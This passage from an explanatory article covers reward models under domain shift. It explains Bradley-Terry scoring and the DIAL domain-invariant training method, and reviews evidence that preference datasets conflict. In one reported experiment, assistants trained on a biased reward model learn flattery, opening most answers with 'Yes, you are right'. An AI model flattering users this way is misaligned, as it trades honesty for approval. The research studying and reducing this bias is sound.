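# When domain-invariant reward models erase real differences in preference

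## Reward models, domains and domain-invariant features

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how well people would like the response. Developers train it on comparisons, each with one prompt, two responses and a label for the response people preferred. They then use the scores to train an AI assistant. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often want to reuse a reward model for a new group of people whose preferences nobody has recorded. Some methods train the model's internal representation of text to look the same in the old setting and the new one. This helps if both groups want the same things, but otherwise it may remove the information the model would need to treat them differently.

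Suppose a company trains a reward model on Reddit votes and uses it to score a customer-support assistant. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets and found that slang raises a Reddit answer's chance of being preferred by about 7 percentage points, holding length constant. Flippant jokes also help on Reddit, but they hurt in HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built from people's conversations with language models. Suppose the company's customers share the HH-RLHF annotators' tastes, and one of them asks why a router keeps dropping its connection. If one reply lists the settings to check and the other makes a flippant joke, the reward model may well score the joke higher. An assistant trained on those scores will learn to joke with customers who find it annoying.

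The figures from Movva and colleagues are correlations within each dataset. They make it likely that the two groups' preferences conflict, but they don't prove a conflict over any particular pair of replies, because nobody showed the same pair to both groups.

### From comparisons to scores

The Reddit votes come from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of 385,000 comparisons that Stanford researchers gathered from 18 of the site's forums. In an example from a cooking forum, a user asks how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another remarks that raspberry stains fade within weeks. The label records which comment got the higher score from voters. Early comments get extra votes because more people see them, so the researchers count a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still has the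 higher score.

A preference label is always relative. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgments, that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

To get from relative labels to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer a to b:

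P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, a large positive difference gives nearly 100%, and a large negative one gives nearly 0%. If the forum-trained model gives the router joke a score of 2.0 and the list of settings a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that people prefer the joke is about 82%.

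Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the labels people gave. As Lambert explains, the usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. In the router example, the penalty is 0.20 if voters chose the joke and 1.70 if they chose the settings. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many thousands of comparisons, the differences between scores come to match the voters' choices as closely as the model allows.

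Only the differences matter. Add any constant c to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and it cancels:

σ((r(x,a) + c) − (r(x,b) + c)) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 100.5 but leaves the predicted probability at 82%. Every comparison is between replies to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any prediction. A reply that scores 3 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than a reply that scores 1 on another. Likewise, much lower average scores in a new setting are not by themselves evidence that people there have different preferences. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number does change the probabilities (doubling them raises the 82% to 95%) but keeps the replies in the same order. The predicted preference flips only if the difference between the two scores changes sign.

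A single score also simplifies what people want. According to the slides for *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, preferences depend on context and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one number. A reward model can account for context only if its input contains some sign of that context.

### Domains, source and target

A domain is a setting with its own prompts, responses and people judging them, such as a forum, a language or a product. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, define it more formally as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels, that is, a specification of how often each input occurs together with each label. For preference data, Movva and colleagues break that distribution into parts:

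P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, two responses)

Customers ask the support assistant about different things than Reddit users ask each other, the assistant's answers come from a language model rather than people, and customers may judge the same two answers differently. How the judgments are collected also matters. Reddit displays each comment's score, and a high score attracts more votes, so Stanford warns that a model trained on this data may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing what others thought.

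The source is the domain that has preference labels, and the target is the domain to which developers want to transfer the reward model. Researchers call the transfer unsupervised when the target has no labels, even though the source does. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) gives this as the common usage, with the goal of doing well on the target. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the same arrangement for preferences. In one test, the source is a Reddit forum for engineering questions, with its votes, and the target is a cooking forum from which the training methods get questions and answers but no human votes.

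The obvious alternative is to collect labels in the target domain. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, which is a lot for a company adapting one product, and adapting it to thirty languages would cost even more. Using the source model unchanged costs nothing but may work badly. Stanford expects poor results between unrelated forums, such as when a model trained on cooking questions judges answers about cars. Even datasets with the same stated purpose can differ greatly. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset from NVIDIA, and the model's accuracy dropped substantially on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

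In their survey, Wilson and Cook separate the domain, meaning the inputs and how often they occur, from the task, which includes the rule that connects inputs to labels. Domain adaptation, as they define it, covers cases where the domain changes and the task stays the same. Two groups who disagree about jokes have different tasks in this sense, so they fall outside the problem. Wilson and Cook do mention users who disagree about what counts as spam, but under multi-domain learning, where the learner can draw on each user's own data. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, allow the source and target to differ in "style, topic, or implicit preference criteria". Work on preferences has thus taken methods from a field that assumed a fixed task and applied them where the task may well change.

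### Features and the domain cue

Inside a reward model, a language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features (the list is also called a representation or an embedding). In the standard design that Lambert describes, the features are the language model's final internal state. A small extra layer, the reward head, computes the score as a weighted sum of the features, so information missing from them cannot affect the score.

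A toy version of the router example has only two features, one for practical detail and one for joking. The list of settings has the features (1, 0) and the joke has (0, 1). A reward head with weights of 0.5 and 2.0 produces the earlier forum scores of 0.5 for the settings and 2.0 for the joke. For the support customers, the weight on joking should be negative. If it is −1.0, the joke scores −1.0 and the probability that people prefer it to the settings falls from 82% to 18%. No single pair of weights is right for both groups, so a reward model that serves both needs features that carry some information about which group the response is for.

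A domain cue is information that reveals which domain a text comes from, such as its language, its topic, the usual length of an answer, or phrasing typical of Reddit posts. In practice, a language model's features contain many such cues because they encode nearly everything about a text.

But a domain cue alone does not change a preference. Suppose the toy model gets a third feature, equal to 1 on the forum and 0 in the support chat. Both replies to a prompt come from the same domain, so the reward head adds the same amount to both scores, and this amount cancels like the free constant. The cue matters only if the network combines it with something that differs between the two replies. When preferences differ between domains, the reward model needs to combine the cue with the qualities people disagree about. For example, the head can give a negative weight to a feature for "joke in a support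 chat" while keeping a positive weight on jokes in general.

Domain-invariant features are features whose distribution is the same in the source and target domains. Wilson and Cook report that most methods that were recent when they wrote tried to align the two domains with such features. A common way to obtain them is adversarial feature alignment, in which a second network is trained to predict which domain the features came from, while the language model is trained to produce features that make this prediction fail. The language model must also predict the source labels correctly, because otherwise it could succeed by producing the same useless features for every text. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, applied this idea to reward models with a method called DIAL, on the premise that "human preferences convey domain-agnostic concepts".

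### Three ways for domains to differ

Whether the premise holds depends on how the source and target differ. The simplest case is covariate shift, where some prompts and responses are more common in one domain than in the other, but people would choose the same response in any given comparison. One of Wu and Choudhury's tests comes close to this. They translated Reddit questions and answers on subjects such as legal advice from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The translated comparisons keep the original votes, so whatever made an answer preferred in English also makes it preferred in Korean. Translation errors aside, language is a domain cue that the reward model can ignore.

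Domains can also differ in how often each label occurs. Under label shift, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues define it, the proportions of the labels change while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a company might record every comparison with the old version of its assistant first and the new version second. If the new version wins 50% of the time in the source data and 70% in the target data, but the pairs it wins look alike in both datasets and so do the pairs it loses, this is label shift. In comparisons, the label proportions depend partly on how the data is recorded, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Stanford randomized the order in its dataset, which makes the labels split roughly 50/50, and the company could do the same to both of its datasets. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses have no order to randomize,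 so this method can't remove the difference if customers of one product approve of 80% of answers and customers of another approve of 40%.

The router joke case is different from both. The prompt and the two responses are the same, but forum voters pick the joke and customers pick the settings. This changes the last part of the formula from Movva and colleagues, the probability of the label given the prompt and the two responses. This kind of difference can exist even when both domains contain the same texts in the same proportions.

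Real domains usually differ in several of these ways at once. Le and colleagues say that the datasets in their experiments may differ simultaneously in prompts, response styles, annotation protocols and preference policies, and that they cannot tell how much of the loss in accuracy comes from each. Unlabelled data from the target can show which questions customers ask and what answers they get, but not which answers they like. A developer with no target labels may therefore be unable to tell whether customers share the forum's taste for jokes or hate them.

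Source labels alone cannot teach the model that customers dislike jokes, even if its features reveal that it is scoring a support chat. But a model that keeps this domain cue could still learn about the customers from other evidence, such as a few target labels. Adversarial alignment makes that harder because it pushes the model to drop whatever separates the domains, and the only labels that counteract this come from the source. A developer may want to remove the cue for the Korean translations, but doing so may be a mistake for the support assistant if it discards information the reward needs.

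## How a domain-invariant reward model is trained and what it has achieved

DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method, adds a second small network, the critic head, to an ordinary reward model. The critic turns the language model's features into a number that helps tell the two domains apart. The reward head learns from labelled source comparisons, but the critic needs only prompts and responses from both domains, so a company could use its existing support chats as target data.

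### Measuring the distance between domains

In 2015, Ganin and colleagues introduced an early form of adversarial alignment, domain-adversarial neural networks, in which the second network is a domain classifier. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal from this classifier to the features, so updates to the features make the domains harder to tell apart instead of easier. DIAL's critic estimates a distance between the two sets of features instead of classifying them. Such a critic, based on the Wasserstein distance, trains more stably than a classifier, according to *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (2020).

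The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving something farther takes more work. Suppose one feature equals 1 for every forum text and 0 for every support chat, and all the other features have the same distribution in both domains. Turning the forum features into support features means moving every text by 1, so the distance is 1. KL divergence, another common measure, can be undefined when two distributions don't overlap, as in this example. The Wasserstein distance is still defined, and it falls as the two sets of features move closer together.

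Finding the cheapest way to move thousands of texts is impractical, so DIAL uses an equivalent formula known as the dual form:

W(source, target) = max over d of [average of d on source − average of d on target]

The maximum is taken over all functions d whose output changes by at most 1 when the features move by a distance of 1. In the example, the best d returns the feature that separates the domains. That feature averages 1 on the forum and 0 in the support chats, so the difference is 1, as before. Without the limit on slope, d could multiply the feature by any number, such as 100, and the distance would grow by the same factor.

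In DIAL, the critic head takes the place of d. A neural network's slope can exceed 1, so Wu and Choudhury add a gradient penalty, (‖∇d‖ − 1)², where ‖∇d‖ is the steepness of the critic's output at a point. The penalty is zero when the steepness is 1 and grows as it moves above or below 1. They apply it to the source features, the target features and random points between the two, since a critic with a slope near 1 at the data points could still be much steeper between the domains.

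### Training the critic and the language model

Training alternates between the critic and the language model. In each round, the algorithm takes a small batch of labelled source comparisons and unlabelled target texts. It first holds the language model fixed and adjusts the critic to maximise

average of d on source − average of d on target − λ_gp × (‖∇d‖ − 1)²

This makes the critic a better estimate of the current distance. The algorithm then holds the critic fixed and adjusts the language model and the reward head to minimise

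−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) + λ × (average of d on source − average of d on target)

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the source labels. The second shrinks as the language model gives source and target texts more similar features. Wu and Choudhury list λ_gp = 1 and λ = 0.01, with three critic updates per round. Although λ is small, the distance it multiplies can be large because Gemma-2b, the language model they used, produces 2,048 features for each text.

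The critic works on single responses and uses no labels, even for the source. Training against it therefore moves the target features as a whole toward the source features, but doesn't ensure that good target answers end up near good source answers. Wu and Choudhury support the combined loss with a proof that the target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance. The proof assumes that one true reward function covers both domains.

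### Three transfers where preferences agree

Wu and Choudhury presented DIAL at a workshop of the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference and tested it on four kinds of transfer. Their main baseline is a reward model trained on the source comparisons and used unchanged. In two other baselines, that model is also trained either to write the preferred source responses or to predict the next word of target texts. They also trained one model on target labels and another on labels from both domains, to show how well DIAL might perform at best without target labels.

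The first test used Reddit posts translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The posts came from three forums, covering legal advice, science and simple explanations, with 13,000 to 20,000 training comparisons each. Averaged over the nine combinations of forum and language, DIAL raised accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661, about the same as that of the model trained on target labels. Accuracy improved most on Korean legal advice, from 0.60 to 0.68. Only simple explanations in Chinese showed no gain, and there the unchanged model already matched the model trained on target labels.

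Plots of the features for Korean legal advice suggest how this works. At the start of training, English and Korean texts form separate clusters, with preferred and rejected answers mixed together in each. Training on English votes alone separates preferred from rejected answers in English but not in Korean. With DIAL, the two languages merge, and the preferred Korean answers end up with the preferred English ones. For a fixed amount of data, the best mix was about 60% labelled English and 40% unlabelled Korean.

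For the second test, Wu and Choudhury had a language model rewrite the posts from the same three forums in formal, correct English. They trained the reward model on the rewrites and tested it on the original posts, with their slang and spelling mistakes. Average accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.703, again with the largest gain on legal advice. The baseline trained to predict the next word of the original posts did no better than the unchanged model, probably because the language model had already been trained on plenty of internet text.

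In the third test, the source was only ten labelled examples from CValues, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and the target was 130,000 unlabelled examples from the same dataset. DIAL raised accuracy from 0.845 to 0.920, averaged over three random choices of the ten examples. Its accuracy depended heavily on the choice, reaching 0.97 with one set but only 0.85 with another. When a reward model is trained on ten examples, its boundary between good and bad responses can fall almost anywhere. Wu and Choudhury illustrate the benefit of unlabelled data with two crescent-shaped clusters of points, where alignment moves the boundary into the gap between the crescents.

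The table compares these results with the fourth test, on student essays. The last column is the gain from DIAL divided by the gain from training on target labels. The essay row shows correlation and the other rows show accuracy, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Transfer | Source model unchanged | DIAL | Trained on target labels | Share of the gain DIAL achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
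| English to three other languages (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 | All |
| Formal rewrites to original posts (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 | About 60% |
| Ten examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 | About half |
| Argument fragments to whole essays (Pearson correlation) | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

In the first three rows, preferences agree by construction. The translations and formal rewrites keep the original Reddit votes, and the ten safety examples are a random sample of the dataset they stand in for. No Korean speaker voted on the Korean answers, so the test can't show whether Korean speakers would have preferred different ones. The language and rewriting tests are also easy because both domains come from the same posts, so a target text usually has a source text with the same meaning and label for the language model to match it to.

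Reward models may also often transfer between languages without domain-invariant training. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, in *Reuse Your Rewards*, applied reward models trained in one language directly to others and found that this worked consistently for summaries and open-ended dialogue. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that English reward models beat models trained in the target language by 3 to 4% on average on a multilingual benchmark. DIAL's gains come from one small language model, Gemma-2b, and Wu and Choudhury suggest that Chinese improved less than Korean and Thai because the model had seen more Chinese in training. A model with better Korean might therefore gain less from domain alignment.

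### Student essays

In the essay test, the source and target labels come from different judgments of different texts. The source is 20,000 fragments of student essays, such as a thesis, a piece of evidence or a rebuttal, mostly 10 to 100 words each. The target is whole essays of about 200 to 600 words. Human annotators scored both, and the datasets come from two competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Wu and Choudhury turned the fragment scores into comparisons by pairing fragments with neighbouring scores, then measured how well the reward model's scores for essays matched the human ones.

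DIAL did much worse here than the model with essay labels. Its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.577, compared with 0.857 for that model. The two baselines with extra training tasks both reached 0.567. Their Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the essays, were 0.562 and 0.558, against 0.556 for DIAL. The standard deviations over three runs are between 0.011 and 0.025, so the results don't show that DIAL was better or worse than either baseline.

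One explanation is that annotators look for different things in fragments and essays. An essay has to hold together over several paragraphs, and nobody can judge that from a single rebuttal. If essay scores depend partly on qualities that fragment scores don't measure, aligning the features can't supply the missing preferences. Wu and Choudhury's explanation is that the tasks are so different that the features are hard to align. Essays are far longer than fragments, which might make alignment fail even if the annotators' standards were identical. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. But the two sets of scores clearly have something in common, since the unchanged fragment model reached 0.516.

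The model trained on both sets of labels reached 0.860 on essays, so adding the fragment labels did no harm. In the language test, adding the English labels raised average accuracy from 0.659 to about 0.68, as one would expect when extra labels express the same preferences. The fragment labels, by contrast, barely improved the result on essays, though the 15,000 essays may have been enough on their own.

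This does not show that one domain-invariant reward model could serve both domains. Wu and Choudhury scored the jointly trained model only on the target domain, so it may have become worse at judging fragments. They also trained it without a critic, so its features could keep cues, such as length, that let it treat fragments and essays differently. A more useful experiment would add essay labels to DIAL while keeping the critic. If the result fell well short of 0.86, the alignment would probably have removed information that essay scores depend on.

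The missing source scores also matter for DIAL itself, because a model can become invariant by getting worse. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that penalties that treat all contexts alike can close a gap by lowering performance where the training signal is reliable. DIAL's preference loss discourages this, but readers can't tell how well it works without source scores.

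### Finding the odd one out

The best evidence for DIAL's premise comes from a small artificial task. Each prompt lists five foods, and the correct response names the one that doesn't belong. If four foods in every source list are fruit, "pick whatever isn't fruit" fits the labels just as well as "pick the odd one out". Only the second rule works when the target lists contain four vegetables and one other food.

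Wu and Choudhury tested all 20 ordered pairs of five categories (desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks). The model trained only on the source had an average accuracy of 0.318, compared with 0.2 for guessing. DIAL averaged 0.559 and did better on every pair, though some gains were small. With vegetables as the source and fruits as the target, accuracy rose from 0.708 to 0.756, while with fruits as the source and snacks as the target, it rose from 0.091 to 0.455. DIAL still picked the wrong food 44% of the time, but training on unlabelled target lists had clearly moved it away from a rule that worked only on the source.

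Wu and Choudhury also describe a version of this task that could make DIAL fail, though they did not run it. Every source list contains fruits and one vegetable, and every target list contains vegetables and one fruit. The language model could align the features of fruits with those of vegetables while the reward head learned "not fruit". The reward model would then get every source list right and reduce the distance between the domains, so both parts of the training loss would improve. But it would wrongly choose a vegetable on every target list.

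They propose using more varied target data, which would force the model to represent whether a food fits its list instead of which category it belongs to. This could work because "pick the odd one out" is correct in both domains. It would not help with the router joke, where the two groups want opposite replies.

### Keeping a reward model up to date

The domain can also shift during reinforcement learning. As the assistant trains on the reward model's scores, its answers drift away from the ones people compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Wu and Choudhury used DIAL to correct this. They treated the labelled answers as the source domain and the assistant's latest answers as the target, and realigned the reward model after each round of training.

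They tested this on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of requests that an assistant should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. A larger language model checked whether the assistant had complied or refused. The assistant improved faster and did better on held-out prompts with the realigned reward model than with a fixed one. They report these results as curves from three runs, and had to keep reducing the learning rate to limit instability. The correct decision for each prompt stayed the same throughout, so this is another case where only the responses changed.

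Wu and Choudhury also ran into instability elsewhere, and needed a lower learning rate for the safety examples and extra regularisation for the rewritten posts. They list the added complexity of adversarial training as a limitation and recommend looking for methods that don't need it.

### Other ways to make rewards invariant

Karouzos and colleagues address the same lack of target labels without aligning features. In their pseudo-labelling method, a larger language model writes a new answer to each target prompt, and training treats this answer as better than the original. They tested the method by adapting a model from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. With a language model as judge, a Llama model fine-tuned on the new answers beat the human-written news summaries 83% of the time, compared with 36% for one fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries. Training on the new answers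 also made the model's outputs much less varied. The method does provide preferences specific to the target domain, but they come from the larger model, so the fine-tuned model learns that model's preferences.

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies invariance to the assistant instead of the reward model. The method sorts the training data into two groups with the largest possible difference in average reward, then trains the assistant to earn a high reward while keeping that difference small. It also lets the assistant depart further from its starting behaviour on the group where it does badly. On prompts that invite harmful answers, GPT-4 preferred the resulting assistant to one from standard reinforcement learning 40% of the time, preferred the standard one 26% of the time, and judged the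 rest ties. Without the group penalty, the two assistants won almost equally often.

This method doesn't change the reward model's features, so it can't remove a domain cue from them. But it assumes the scores are correct and compares average scores across different prompts. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the preference comparisons used to train the reward model, so a group may appear to be doing badly only because the model happens to give low scores to every answer to its prompts.

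Adversarial training can also sort information instead of deleting it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the features into two parts and gives only one to the reward head. An adversary tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and gradient reversal removes whatever lets it succeed. This is meant to put everything relevant to preferences in the part the reward head uses and leave things like length and flattery in the other. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better-trained assistants on mathematics and dialogue. However, what counts as relevant depends on the training labels. If all the labels come from the forum, a feature that identifies support chats doesn't help predict them, so it can end up in the part the reward head doesn't use.

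In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the developer to name the irrelevant factor. For length, they sort responses into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. They measure these differences with maximum mean discrepancy, which, like the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, is based on the function whose average differs most between two groups. Maximum mean discrepancy can be computed with a fixed formula, so there is no critic to train. One version applies the penalty to all responses together. Another applies it separately to preferred and rejected responses, which allows longer answers to score higher on average if people preferred more of them.

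To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues built a dataset where the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right" 80% of the time. They then trained assistants on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, for 93% of the prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase. The penalty on all responses reduced this to 63%, and the separate penalties reduced it to 20%.

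Removing a bias sometimes reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues linked positive ratings to particular subjects, such as music, in IMDB film reviews and trained models to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The models were biased toward classifying reviews that mention music as positive. The separate penalties reduced this bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on those reviews fell from 74% to 56%. The penalty on all responses reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%. On Yelp restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and raised accuracy to well over 90%.

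These penalties are narrower than DIAL's, because they target one named factor instead of everything that separates two domains. They still depend on the developer being right that the factor is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality in their method means what the user believes to be true. A developer who lists length as irrelevant will get a reward model trained to ignore it, even if support customers want shorter answers than forum readers do.

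## What it means for preferences to differ between domains

Whether a reward model should ignore length, slang or a domain cue depends largely on whether people in the two domains want different things. Datasets can disagree for many other reasons, so an exact test is useful. The test is whether the preferred response changes when the prompt and both responses stay the same and only the domain changes.

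### Changing only the domain

Write p_d(x, a, b) for the share of people in domain d who prefer response a to response b as a reply to prompt x. A preference reversal occurs when

p_source(x, a, b) > 1/2 and p_target(x, a, b) < 1/2

or the same with the domains swapped. If 82% of forum voters but only 18% of support customers prefer the joke about the router to the list of settings, the preference reverses. If 60% of customers prefer the joke, the groups still differ, but ranking the joke first is right for both.

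The reversal share is the fraction of comparisons on which preferences reverse between the source and target domains. If a reward model always ranks responses as the source majority would, it gets that fraction of the target's comparisons wrong. Two domains rarely contain identical comparisons, so measuring the share in existing data requires matching comparisons by their features.

A reversal can happen because the two groups have different tastes, or because the same people want different things in different situations. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are non-basic. Doctors and patients, for example,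 may need different answers to the same medical question, and good manners vary from place to place.

They also derive a limit on the error a reward model makes when it has to work out the context for itself. Let Δ_c be the true difference in score between two responses in context c, let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate of that difference, and let ĉ be the context the model assumes. Then

error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

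The first term is zero if the model has learned exactly what people want in context c. The second is zero if the model identifies the context correctly or if the context makes no difference. For the router joke, the true difference is 1.5 on the forum and −1.5 in the support chat. A model that has learned both values but mistakes the support chat for the forum has an error of |−1.5 − 1.5| = 3 and ranks the joke first. A model that cannot tell the contexts apart and averages them predicts a difference of zero, which gives each reply a 50% chance of being preferred even though both groups have a clear favourite.

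### Differences that only look like reversals

The same feature can make replies more popular on average in one domain and less popular in another, even if people in both domains would make the same choice between any two replies to a given prompt, because the mix of prompts differs. Suppose that in both domains a joke raises a reply's chance of being preferred by 10 percentage points on light-hearted questions and lowers it by 10 on serious ones. If 80% of forum questions are light-hearted and 80% of support questions are serious, jokes will help by 6 points on average on the forum and hurt by 6 points in the support chat. A reward model that takes the question into account can score jokes correctly in both domains without knowing which domain a question came from.

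Labels can also differ between domains because the candidate responses differ. A joke may beat a wrong answer on the forum and lose to a correct one in the support chat, even if both groups would choose the same way when shown the same pair. A narrow set of candidates can hide a real difference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that appeals to their faith and others want a secular one, but the labels can't show this if the language model never writes a religious reply. When the researchers drew four responses independently from a model, the usual practice, 15% of the sets on average included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking the model for four responses at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

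Careless labelling is another possible cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Random mistakes weaken the observed preference but don't reverse it as long as annotators make them less than half the time. If annotators pick the wrong button a fraction ε of the time, a true share p is observed as (1 − 2ε)p + ε, so 82% becomes 69% when ε is 20%.

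With only a few labels, two groups can appear to differ when their preferences are the same. If 82% of each group prefer the joke and one person from each group judges it, their labels will conflict about 30% of the time. With ten people in a group, the chance that most of them pick the settings is only about 0.4%. Larger samples don't correct mistakes that all go in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) suspect that annotators form a first impression of a response and then find more errors in it if they dislike it. Two groups that both want accurate answers could therefore give opposite labels if different things make a good first impression on them.

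Finally, a quality can accompany bad responses in one dataset even though nobody dislikes it. Movva and colleagues report that in Community Alignment, a preference dataset released by Zhang and colleagues, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most likely, the subject was irrelevant to what users had asked. One wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and got a recommendation to rent or buy second-hand, and another wanted help building a website and got advice about hosting with renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main reason, since 75% of the dataset's annotators call themselves centrist or left-leaning. A dataset of questions about recycling might show the opposite effect even if the same people labelled it.

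### Opposite effects in real datasets

The sustainability figure comes from Movva and colleagues' ICLR 2026 study, which also provides the best evidence that preference datasets conflict. They looked for whatever distinguishes the two responses in each comparison, whereas earlier work mostly tested qualities that researchers had chosen in advance, such as politeness or length.

The researchers used an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a vector and subtracted one vector from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few entries from a list it learns, on these differences. For every dataset it learned 32 traits, about four of which applied to a typical pair. They gave a language model five pairs in which a trait was strong, and it wrote a short description of the trait, such as "uses emojis". They checked each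 description on 300 other pairs and discarded those that didn't match the trait reliably.

To find out which traits people liked, they fitted a logistic regression for each one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly response A shows the trait than response B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ separates the effect of the trait from that of length. For example, if informal answers on Reddit also tend to be short, a dislike of short answers does not show up as a dislike of informality. The researchers reported each effect as a change in win rate, the predicted chance that people prefer a response.

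The seven datasets are the Reddit votes, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM, Chat Arena, PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture called Tulu 3. PRISM's annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with language models, and Chat Arena collects votes from visitors who compare chatbots. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because they wanted to study taste and judgment.

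The traits explain a good part of people's choices. Averaged over five datasets, they achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF they achieved only 30%, so much of what its annotators wanted is missing from the list. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one trait active for the pair of responses being compared, versus 33% for randomly chosen traits.

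Nearly everyone liked direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table shows some that conflict.

| Subject | One dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Chat Arena: refuses the user's request, −31 points | HH-RLHF: engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing, −14 |
| Tone | Reddit: informal language or slang, +7 | PRISM: neutral, formal tone, +9 |
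| Certainty | Reddit: definitive, unqualified answer, +8 | PRISM: definitive opinions instead of neutrality, −8 |
| Advice | Reddit: anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, +10 | Community Alignment: practical steps instead of advice about mindset, +17 |

The autoencoder learned a separate list of traits for each dataset, so the traits in the same row aren't exact opposites. For a fairer test, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general traits and had a language model label them in 10,000 comparisons from each of five datasets, and the preferences still conflicted. Chat Arena's voters, like Reddit's, favoured flippant jokes, while the HH-RLHF annotators disliked them. Chat Arena's voters also strongly preferred an informal tone, but a dislike of informality was the largest effect in PRISM. A critical stance that emphasises harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.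 Reddit's liking for jokes may be modest, though, since answering with a joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance added only 3 points in the regression on Reddit's own traits.

Refusals are a stronger candidate for a reversal, but the figures don't prove one. The Chat Arena trait covers refusals of any request, and the pairs that show it most strongly include many requests for sexual or grotesque fiction. The HH-RLHF trait is about violent and illegal requests. Arena voters and HH-RLHF annotators might both want a chatbot to write lurid stories and to refuse to help with a burglary. But when Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs, they found that voters overwhelmingly chose unsafe replies over correct refusals. Voters also still favoured sexual content after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals can't be the whole explanation. Settling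 the question would require showing the same pairs to both groups.

Opposite averages can cause trouble for a reward model even when no preference reverses. In the example where everyone likes jokes only in reply to light-hearted questions, suppose the model's features record whether a reply contains a joke but not whether the question is serious. The best weight on jokes is then positive for the forum and negative for the support chat, and the features don't distinguish this case from one where people disagree about jokes. The reversal share therefore depends on how the model represents a comparison as well as on what people want.

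### When the situation or the person changes

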